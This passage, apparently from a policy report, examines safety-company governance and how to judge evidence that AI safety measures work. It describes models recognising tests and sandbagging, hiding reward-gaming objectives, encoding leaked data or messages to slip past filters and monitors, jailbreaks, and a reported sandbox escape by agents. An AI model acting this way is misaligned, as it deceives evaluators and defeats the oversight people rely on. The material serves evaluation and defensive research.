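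Goodfire, a public benefit corporation founded in 2024, is the best test of whether investors will pay for interpretability. It raised $50 million in April 2025 from a group that included Anthropic, and another $150 million in February 2026. It sells tools and expertise for examining and changing what happens inside a model. Some of its work is on scientific models. With the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, it looked for biological concepts inside Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Drug companies might pay well for such discoveries, and the methods may carry over to language models. But drug companies don't need to check a DNA model for deception, so their demand could shift Goodfire's staff towards biology.

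Whether a company drifts from its mission seems to depend on how far that mission is from what customers want and how much money the company needs. Irregular's customers want the security tests it was set up to provide, and it can run them on tens of millions of dollars. OpenAI decided it had to train frontier models, which cost billions, and the investors who could supply that much wanted products.

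### How much eight cases can support

Eight organisations are too few to estimate how often safety companies drift, and these eight are unusual in being well known. Companies that closed early are harder to find, and leaving them out can bias the estimate. Suppose 20 safety companies start up. Ten refuse to change their plans when sales are poor, and eight of those close. The other ten switch to something more profitable, and two of those close. Eight of the ten survivors have changed course, so an observer who counts only survivors will conclude that 80% of safety companies drift, although only half did. The bias could also go the other way if larger firms tend to absorb the companies that drift, because those companies would no longer be counted.

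The eight organisations are also closely connected. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and OpenAI's former chief scientist founded Safe Superintelligence. Gross backed Conjecture and then helped run Safe Superintelligence, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, and Kolter has roles at both Gray Swan and OpenAI. The organisations hired from the same small field, and most raised money during the same boom. They therefore amount to fewer than eight independent cases, and a company founded after the boom could turn out quite differently.

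No one knows what would have happened without these companies, either. If Anthropic had never existed, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful. Or OpenAI might have done less safety research, even with less competition. Howell could compare energy firms that narrowly won a grant with firms that narrowly missed one, but no similar comparison group exists for Anthropic.

OpenAI's failure to keep its computing pledge shows that a safety mission doesn't guarantee safety work. But companies founded to work on safety don't always abandon it, since Irregular and Apollo have so far kept working on their original subjects. A public funder can't tell much from a company's founding statement, and would learn more by asking what its staff worked on last month.

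### The 2026 resignations

Some of the best-informed evidence about the large developers comes from their current and recent employees. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI announced in one week of February 2026 that they were leaving. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, warned that "the world is in peril". 10News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that when Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI, she published a newspaper essay comparing the company's mistakes to Facebook's.

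Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew more attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the companies, but he did not call it fake. Researchers can see the hazards and carry on anyway because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He also objected to private companies making this decision on their own.

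Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that such a plan was not clearly on track. Hubinger was posting personally, not for the company, but his post is strong evidence because he knows the work and has professional reasons to make it sound better than it is.

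Amodei answered a few days later with a plan for developing AI more cautiously. At the end of the month, the heads of the AI companies met President Trump and signed a non-binding promise to adopt more safety measures. The Ukrainian news report *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (Сизов, 2026) covers both events and describes the promise as apparently written in a hurry.

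David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. OpenAI practises "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, watching for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. Robinson argues that this approach guarantees occasional failures, and that they get bigger as the systems get more powerful. He wants the layers of backup and slow planning that are normal in nuclear power and aviation.

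OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage. A spokesperson told Reuters that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down" (*OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026). *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) describes the company as pausing training at the time. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

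OpenAI's handling of the GPT-4o update supports both sides, since the company released it despite its testers' doubts but began withdrawing it after three days. That was quick enough for a chatbot that flatters people, but would be far too slow for a system that copied itself out of OpenAI's computers on the first day.

People who resign publicly are not typical of staff, and those who stay often own shares that would lose value if their employer slowed down. Yet the two groups largely agree on the facts. Coxon and Hubinger both think AI could kill everyone, but they disagree about whether having a careful company at the frontier is better than leaving the frontier to others. A grant to an outside safety company lets a researcher who agrees with Coxon keep working on the problem, though it doesn't settle that disagreement.

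### Trustees, profit caps and public benefit status

OpenAI and Anthropic both expected commercial pressure and adopted legal devices to resist it. Weiss examines three of them and finds each one fragile.

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The trust owns a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors, and eventually most of them. However, a large enough majority of the shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

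OpenAI gave similar power to the board of its non-profit parent. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Microsoft offered to hire him, almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit, and investors considered writing their holdings down to zero. He returned five days later, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but the company could not survive without the people who supported him.

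Even trustees who care only about society's interests may give way to an investor's threat. In an example from Weiss, a start-up with such trustees has a product whose net value to society could be positive or negative, and a safety feature would add 10 to that value. An investor threatens to cut off the company's money, which would close it down, unless it releases the product immediately without the feature.

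| Net value without the feature | Net value with it | Trustees' choice without the threat | Trustees' choice under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release | No release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | No release, and the company closes | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without the feature | 10 |

The loss is biggest for the best product, because the trustees would rather release it in a worse form than lose it altogether. Weiss concludes that only trustees who rejected risk regardless of the benefits could withstand this pressure, and that they would block products society is better off having. But an investor that closes a company loses its own investment. An investor that expected the trustees to refuse might never threaten to close the company, so stubborn trustees could do better than they do in the table.

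Weiss also doubts that outsiders are always competent to judge. Founders know their technology far better than any trustee, so trustees who distrust them may block something harmless. That would be a real drawback for a music recommendation service, but when a system could cause a catastrophe, it may be reasonable to block ten harmless releases in order to stop one dangerous one.

A profit cap limits what investors can earn, in the hope that they will push less hard for profit. OpenAI's first outside investors could receive up to 100 times their money, with anything above that going to the non-profit. But many investors in AI want something other than investment returns. Deals involving corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% ranked financial returns above strategic aims such as early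 access to technology. A profit cap would do little to restrain a cloud provider that invests to sell more computing.

Caps can also turn investors against safety. Weiss imagines a company worth $100 million with two equal owners, only one of whom has a cap. A safety feature has a 50% chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million. On average it adds $5 million, so the uncapped owner gains $2.5 million and supports it. Suppose the other owner's cap is $50 million. That owner would receive $50 million if the company's value rises and $45 million if it falls, an average of $47.5 million. This is $2.5 million less than without the feature, so the capped owner has a reason to vote against it. A cap of $500 million would have no effect in this example. OpenAI appears to have dropped its caps when it restructured in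 October 2025.

Public benefit status is the weakest of the three devices. OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation in the same restructuring, under the control of the non-profit. Courts accept the way directors balance purpose and profit if their decision was informed, disinterested and not completely unreasonable, and no shareholder is reported to have sued in Delaware to enforce a company's public purpose. The status also adds little protection for careful directors, because directors of an ordinary company can already spend money on safety if they believe it will pay off in the long run.

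These devices also have drawbacks. Investors may pay less for shares in a company they can't control, and employees may prefer an employer whose shares have no cap. Celebrated founders can get investors and employees to accept such terms, but a typical start-up probably can't, so the small safety companies that a government might fund are among the least able to bind themselves in this way. Weiss counts slower progress in AI as another drawback, whatever the risks of the technology, though readers who share Christiano's fears about the next three years would see it as a benefit.

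Weiss advises regulators to look past the formal structure and ask whom the company could not survive without. A government that invests in a safety company could ask the same question when setting its terms. Delaware law lets companies give a shareholder a veto over particular decisions, so the government could ask for one over a sale of the company or the closure of its alignment team. But a veto can't make researchers stay. In 2024 Amazon, Google and Microsoft hired the staff of the AI start-ups Adept, Character.AI and Inflection and licensed their technology, without buying the companies. A frontier developer could hire the researchers of a ten-person safety company in the same way, despite the government's veto over a sale.

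## What evidence would show that a safety measure works

A checkable claim about a safety measure names the system, the measure, the harm, the conditions of use and the failure rate that the buyer will tolerate. A claim that a filter "makes AI safe" is too vague to check. A company could instead claim that when members of the public use version 4 of a chatbot through a ministry's website, version 2 of the filter will let through at most one in 10,000 requests for help making a nerve agent. If the claim leaves out any of these details, the company can explain away a failure, for example by saying that it built the filter for an older model or never promised to stop requests in Welsh.

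Buyers may not want to state a tolerated failure rate, because it means accepting some failures in advance, but safety engineers do this routinely. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, give the example of nuclear power, where some risk of a radiological spill always remains and regulators, operators and others have to decide how much to accept. British safety regulation uses the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company keeps reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The standard is harder to apply if the possible harm is human extinction, because almost any cost could then seem proportionate.

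### What clean tests show

The simplest evidence is a run of tests without a failure. Suppose a company runs n independent tests and the true failure rate is p. The chance that all n tests come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

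If a safety measure has no failures in 3,000 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. The true number might be zero, but 3,000 tests are too few to rule out 1,000. As *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) puts it, "zero is not a rate". To lower that upper limit to one failure a day, the company would need three million tests without a failure.

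Testing therefore works well for failures that are fairly common or fairly harmless. Testing for rare disasters is expensive, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a model's uses often outnumber its tests by orders of magnitude. Its method tracks a continuous measure of risk that grows predictably with the number of queries, and extends the trend to the number expected in real use. The ALE method deliberately makes a failure more common so that it can be counted, then estimates the original rate. Both methods need far fewer tests, but the buyer has to trust the extrapolation.

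Clean results are even harder to interpret when a dangerous task has several steps. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a task with four steps. A tester starts an AI agent at each step ten times, and all 40 attempts fail. The buyer wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. The test results meet that standard for up to 169 attempts if every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

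An agent that has to complete four steps is much more likely to finish if it keeps its progress after a failure, because it doesn't need four successes in a row. Suppose each step has a one in 1,000 chance of success and the agent gets 100 attempts. Its chance of finishing is about four in a million if it keeps its progress, but about one in 10 billion if it has to start again after each failure. Many agents can save their work, so a buyer should ask whether the tester assumed that the agent could.

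### When tests stop representing real use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble real use, but either assumption may be wrong. If a company writes 30 questions and makes 100 slightly reworded copies of each, it may have closer to 30 independent tests than 3,000, and the bound on the failure rate would then be about 10%.

A model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It can do so from clues such as an invented company name or an overly tidy inbox. Volkswagen's diesel cars showed the danger when their software recognised laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution properly only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model might learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

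If a model recognises that it is being tested, the result is wrong only if the model behaves differently because of it. Evidence on whether models do so is mixed, according to the short review in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). One group found that models' behaviour changed little when they mentioned being in a test, and another found that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities. The error can go in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model might behave well because it recognises the test, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

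Suppose a model recognises 2,700 of the 3,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 provide evidence about ordinary use, so the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%, or up to 10,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. If it recognises all 3,000, passing them provides no evidence about ordinary use. The buyer usually can't tell how many tests the model recognised, because its output may not show it. Researchers have begun to study this unstated recognition, for example in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

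People change their behaviour too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a driverless car that covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in. This is good evidence about the next million miles only if the roads stay the same, and other motorists may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. Attackers are a bigger problem because they look for failures. A filter might miss only one in a million ordinary requests, but if someone finds a wording that gets past it and posts that wording online, the filter could miss every request that uses it. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

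AI agents can search for vulnerabilities themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment, which the company had tested and validated, to attack Hugging Face. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reports that the agents got out by chaining together several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Test results can also become outdated when the developer updates the model. The version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users was an update to a model already in use, so earlier tests of how much the model flattered people would not have covered it. A supplier can rerun its tests after each update, as long as the developer has not trained the new version on them.

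### Detectors and planted faults

Some safety measures are meant to detect faults in a model, not prevent them. Researchers can test a detector on models in which they have deliberately planted faults. For example, they might train a model to conceal information it has learned, then check whether the detector flags it. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study. In 2025, AISI used planted faults to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

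Two numbers describe how well a detector works. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty models that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound models that it flags. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 5% false alarms sounds excellent. Suppose a government runs it on 10,000 models, of which 1%, or 100, are faulty. It flags 95 of the faulty models. But it also flags 5% of the 9,900 sound ones, which is 495. Only 95 of its 590 alarms are right, or about 16%. In general:

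share of alarms that are right = sf / (sf + a(1 − f))

Here s is the sensitivity, a is the false-alarm rate and f is the share of models that are faulty.

An alarm is still useful because a flagged model has a 16% chance of having a fault, up from 1%, which is enough to justify a closer look. Reducing false alarms would improve the detector most. If the false alarm rate fell from 5% to 0.1%, about 90% of alarms would be correct. Alternatively, a second detector with the original error rates could check the flagged models. About 78% of the models flagged by both would have a fault, but only if the two detectors made their mistakes independently. Detectors that rely on the same clue will often be wrong about the same model.

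The detector passes 9,410 models, of which only five are faulty, mostly because faults were rare to begin with. If half of the 10,000 models were faulty, 5% of those that passed would be faulty too. Nobody knows how common concealed misalignment is, so a buyer cannot judge from a supplier's sensitivity figure alone how much to trust an alarm or a pass.

The sensitivity figure may also be too high. A detector that catches all 20 planted faults could still miss about 14% of similar ones, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Real faults may also differ from planted ones, because researchers can plant only the kinds they have thought of. AISI built a monitor to catch models cheating in its tests and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. It then estimated how much the monitor missed by trying it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. AISI still treats the monitor's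 counts as minimums. The hand-found examples may leave out cheating too subtle for people to notice.

In the extreme case, a detector might be unable to find a hidden trigger in a model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention triggers that somebody can build in so that finding them is as hard as breaking a code.

### Looking inside a model and reading its reasoning

Inspecting a model's internal activity might show whether it recognised that it was being tested. One tool for this is a probe, a simple program that learns to detect a particular kind of internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that probes could tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance in all six models it examined. With a good enough probe, a tester could discard the tests that a model had recognised and apply the rule of three to the rest.

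Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and observe how it behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment on a model trained to behave differently in tests. Researchers adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A supplier that could do this reliably would have much better evidence than a test that found no problems, because it would no longer need to disguise the test.

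However, probes can mislead because test prompts often have a distinctive format, such as multiple-choice answers, and a probe might respond to the format even if the model has not recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats responding to the format and recognising a test as separate questions. It says that safety claims based on standard tests can be misleading unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. Inspection also requires access to the model's internals, which a developer may refuse to give an outside company. Even with access, researchers may find no signs of deception because they looked for the wrong ones.

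Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text, called a chain of thought, is much easier to read than their internal activity. It can reveal why a model did something, such as whether an agent deleted a file because it thought the file was a duplicate or because it wanted to hide a mistake. A written plan to tamper with a test is strong evidence of a problem, but innocent reasoning is weaker evidence that there isn't one, because a model can do some of its thinking without writing it down.

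AI systems' written reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence. The AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), states that "alignment is not solved".

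OpenAI also expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that better basic training improves a model's ability to reason without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can increase its control over what it does write. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect. The trend is awkward for OpenAI, which describes the ability to monitor its models as a core pillar of its safety cases and has relied partly on written reasoning to monitor them. A buyer would need evidence for each new model that its written reasoning still reflected what it was doing.

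### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, based on different kinds of evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and the aerospace, car and offshore energy industries also use it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage AI companies to produce and share safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety policies.

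Each safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a benefits office wants an AI agent to write a million letters a year without sending personal data to the wrong people. A very short safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent and its outgoing filter will together cause fewer than one data leak a year on average. |
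| Argument | A leak happens only if the agent puts the wrong data in a letter and the filter misses it. |
| Evidence about the agent | It wrote 30,000 test letters with no wrong data in any of them. |
| Evidence about the filter | It blocked all 3,000 letters in which testers had planted wrong data. |

By the rule of three, the agent puts wrong data in at most one letter in 10,000, or 100 a year, and the filter misses at most one in 1,000 of those. Multiplying the two gives 0.1 leaks a year, or one every ten years, which is well within the claim. (Each bound has 95% confidence, so the buyer can be at least 90% confident that both hold.)

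The multiplication works only if the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the filter's. That is plausible for an agent that occasionally mixes up two people with the same name. But a misaligned agent trying to leak data could choose a form that the filter doesn't recognise, such as spelling out a number with the first letter of each sentence. All 100 bad letters might then get through. Test results alone would have hidden this assumption, but writing the argument down lets a reviewer see it and ask for evidence about it.

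Feakins and colleagues, safety specialists at the University of York, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the argument. AI researchers tend to start a safety case when the model is finished and argue that testers have found nothing wrong with it. Some safety cases also present evidence for a claim without an argument connecting the two. Feakins and colleagues cite one that did this for the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyber-attack.

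In the benefits office example, a fuller case would cover how the developer trained the agent, who can change its instructions, what staff do when the filter raises an alarm, and when the office will switch the agent off. The office would keep updating the case while it used the agent. Without this work, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document written to justify a decision somebody has already made.

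Safety cases are also difficult to apply to AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that safety cases in aviation and nuclear power rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. An AI agent that can install new tools has no clear boundary, and its developer may replace its underlying model every few months. A safety case is also only as strong as its evidence, which for alignment still comes mostly from tests, detectors and written reasoning.

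### Mathematical proof

Better theory, added to testing, made bridges safer. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, according to Dalrymple and colleagues. Once engineers understood the forces involved, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Some researchers hope to go further in AI and replace much of the testing with mathematical proof.

Testing can prove that a program is unsafe by finding a single failure, but passing any finite number of tests doesn't prove that it is safe, because the next input might break it. Kang and Kim show that a more skilful AI tester would find more faults, but with a limited number of tries there would always be unsafe programs in which it found none. A proof covers every case at once, just as mathematicians can prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even without checking each pair.

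ARIA's programme uses the design described in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which has three components. A mathematical specification defines what is safe, a world model describes the AI system's surroundings, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the modelled world. The verifier produces a proof or an upper limit on the chance of failure.

One of the paper's examples is a machine that makes DNA to order and provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specification could be a rule that the machine makes only sequences on an approved list. The world model would describe how the machine's software and hardware respond to every possible command, including an attacker's. The verifier would check a proof that no command can make the machine produce a sequence outside the list.

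The paper also grades each component, which could help a buyer judge how strong a guarantee the word "verified" refers to. Verifiers run from level 0, with no measurable guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ordinary testing is at levels 1 and 2. The paper counts a guarantee as strong only from level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. For specifications, level 1 is the opinion of a group of human judges, and level 7 is a complete description of everything people might want in every situation, which nobody knows how to write.

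Even a perfect safety proof can fail in reality if the world model is wrong. If the model has a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.1% and the system takes 1,000 steps, that minimum is only about 37%. Shorter tasks are easier to guarantee, so the paper suggests approving a system for a limited time and shutting it down unless it passes again.

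The biggest practical obstacle used to be the labour of experts, who had to write the proofs. AI is removing that obstacle. Kang and Kim describe the more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's model generated and the company published in October 2026, many with versions that a computer can check. The checker can be a few hundred lines of code that people wrote and understand. The remaining question is whether a correct proof is about the right thing.

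In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that formal proof won't be able to show that a safety measure works against the most serious AI threats. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had proved that certain bugs would not make its landing software fail, but not that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. Makers of driverless cars likewise use formal proofs for parts of the software, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

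Dickson also doubts that anyone can build good enough world models. He argues that to predict exactly how a new virus would affect a person, researchers would have to simulate a whole human body, with some 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 the leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Researchers would also need detailed starting measurements of the body, which nobody has.

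Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as its errors are on the safe side. For example, researchers could show that a virus can't infect people by checking that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating what happens next. This check would err on the safe side by rejecting some useful gene therapies. A separate monitor could also compare the model's predictions with what actually happens and switch to a simpler backup system if they diverged.

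Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the original proposal and declined co-authorship, is unconvinced. He argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even with a proof, somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. In a comment on Ammann's article, he called the approach "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration. He also pointed out that supporters use narrow, well-understood examples to argue that proofs are feasible, but justify the importance of the work by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees.

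That criticism seems fair, and Ammann concedes part of it. She doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is safe. She recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and secure software.

Even for software, some kinds of safety are much easier to specify than others. A commenter on Dickson's article notes that a programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is far harder to prove that the program will never set off an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of normal-looking requests, because the proof would have to cover every system the program might contact. A review of 38 studies, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), also identifies specification as a bottleneck. When AI models translate ordinary instructions into formal rules, the rules usually have the right form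 but often the wrong meaning, so a proof based on them could give false confidence.

Engineers can design a system so that its safety is provable, and refuse to use one that comes without a proof. Some critics argue that proving AI safe is impossible in principle. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed verifier can certify every safe behaviour once behaviours become complex enough. But a buyer doesn't need a verifier that covers everything, and some programs are easy to predict. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops.

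### Judging a system more capable than its judges

All this evidence gets weaker if an AI system is better than its judges at almost everything, including working out what they want to see. The first argument to fail would be that the system is safe because it lacks the skill to do harm. Developers can make that argument for weaker models, but it would be false for this one.

Clean test results would also lose most of their value, since such a system could probably recognise tests and behave well for as long as necessary. A failure would still be informative, because getting past a filter once would disprove the claim that the system couldn't. Researchers can measure a detector's sensitivity only to deceptions they know how to plant, and this system might invent others. The system's written reasoning would be weak evidence if it could think without writing or choose what to reveal.

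Inspecting the system's internals might give more reliable evidence, because it does not depend on the system's cooperation in the same way. But people would still have to understand what they found, and some of it might have no equivalent in human thinking. They could ask another AI to explain it, but they would then need evidence that the other AI was honest.

Checked proofs hold up best when the system is untrusted, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The system could submit a plan with a proof that the plan meets the specification, and a simple program would reject any plan whose proof failed the check. Ammann describes a further precaution against hidden messages. If a task has many correct answers, a system could pass information to an accomplice through its choice of answer. But if the checker also requires proof that the answer is the only correct one, the system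 can only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information.

This approach works only for tasks that people can specify, and only if the system can't get around the checker. Even with a proof about one DNA machine, the system could persuade someone to use a different machine. Ammann herself limits the approach to systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles, because a world model could not account for physics that its builders didn't know.

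Even in theory, there may be a limit to what a safe and trusted system can do. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and trust as the assumption that the system is safe. They prove that a system that is both safe and trusted cannot always match or exceed human ability. These definitions are strict, and a buyer might accept a system that very rarely makes false claims.

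A ministry could therefore get excellent evidence that a control program written by such a system would keep every power line within its limit, at least in the modelled grid. But the ministry would have very little evidence about what the system would do if someone gave it direct control of the grid and told it to use its judgment.

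## What tests of safety measures have found

Researchers have gathered several of these kinds of evidence on real models. Frontier developers ran or helped run most of the best-known studies, because outsiders can rarely retrain a frontier model or examine its internals.

### Safety scores that mostly track ability

The easiest evidence for a supplier to offer is a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether models that do well on safety benchmarks are safer or just more capable. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, led the work.

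The researchers combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics problems and medical exam questions, into one ability score for each model. They weighted the tests so that the score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%. They then compared the models' ranking by ability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% means that they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to be less safe.

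| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user wants | −66.8% |

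Scores on ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench correlated with ability at least as strongly as the ability tests correlated with one another, which was 67.5% on average. A company could add a useless safety measure to a more capable model and still report higher scores on all three, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy benchmark test how it behaves. More capable models did worse on the two tests of behavior. Results also depend on the formula used. For example, a well-calibrated model that gives answers with 70% confidence is right 70% of the time, but one common measure of calibration had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and another had a 20.1% correlation.

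A safety benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with general capability, since a model that knows more medicine should give fewer dangerous answers about drugs. But the safety measure may have contributed nothing to a high score. A buyer can check by asking for the same model's score with and without the measure.

Later work suggests that safety benchmarks also disagree with each other. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a group of independent researchers, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, gives a model records of what agents did and asks whether each record is unsafe. Its main score is

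F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged records that are unsafe. In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 52.7%. Its score of 0.69 is higher than those of five of the 21 models with usable results, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones.

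Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of the 18. AgentHarm rates an agent as safer when it completes less of a harmful task, whatever the reason, so a weak model may look safe because it cannot do the tasks.

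Small comparisons can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm when they compared seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 with 18 models. A supplier that compares its product with six rivals could easily report a pattern that is due only to chance.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those with the same capability label ranked models consistently, but those with the same safety label did not. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because a word like "safety" covers several properties. Other weaknesses are easier to fix. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 143 of the safety benchmarks it reviewed (68%) test only a single exchange with the model, which poorly represents the work of an agent that runs for hours. *EvalSafetyGap*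 (2026) cites a review of language model benchmarks which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Looking for a fault that somebody has hidden

An audit can probe more deeply than a benchmark because the auditors can follow up on anything suspicious. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model the objective of gaming its reward system and trained it to conceal this. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result was encouraging, but it came from one planted objective in one model, and the same people could not repeat the exercise once they knew the answer.

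Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set auditors a harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Most of the researchers worked for AISI, so British taxpayers paid for much of the study. Others came from Anthropic and FAR.AI, a non-profit.

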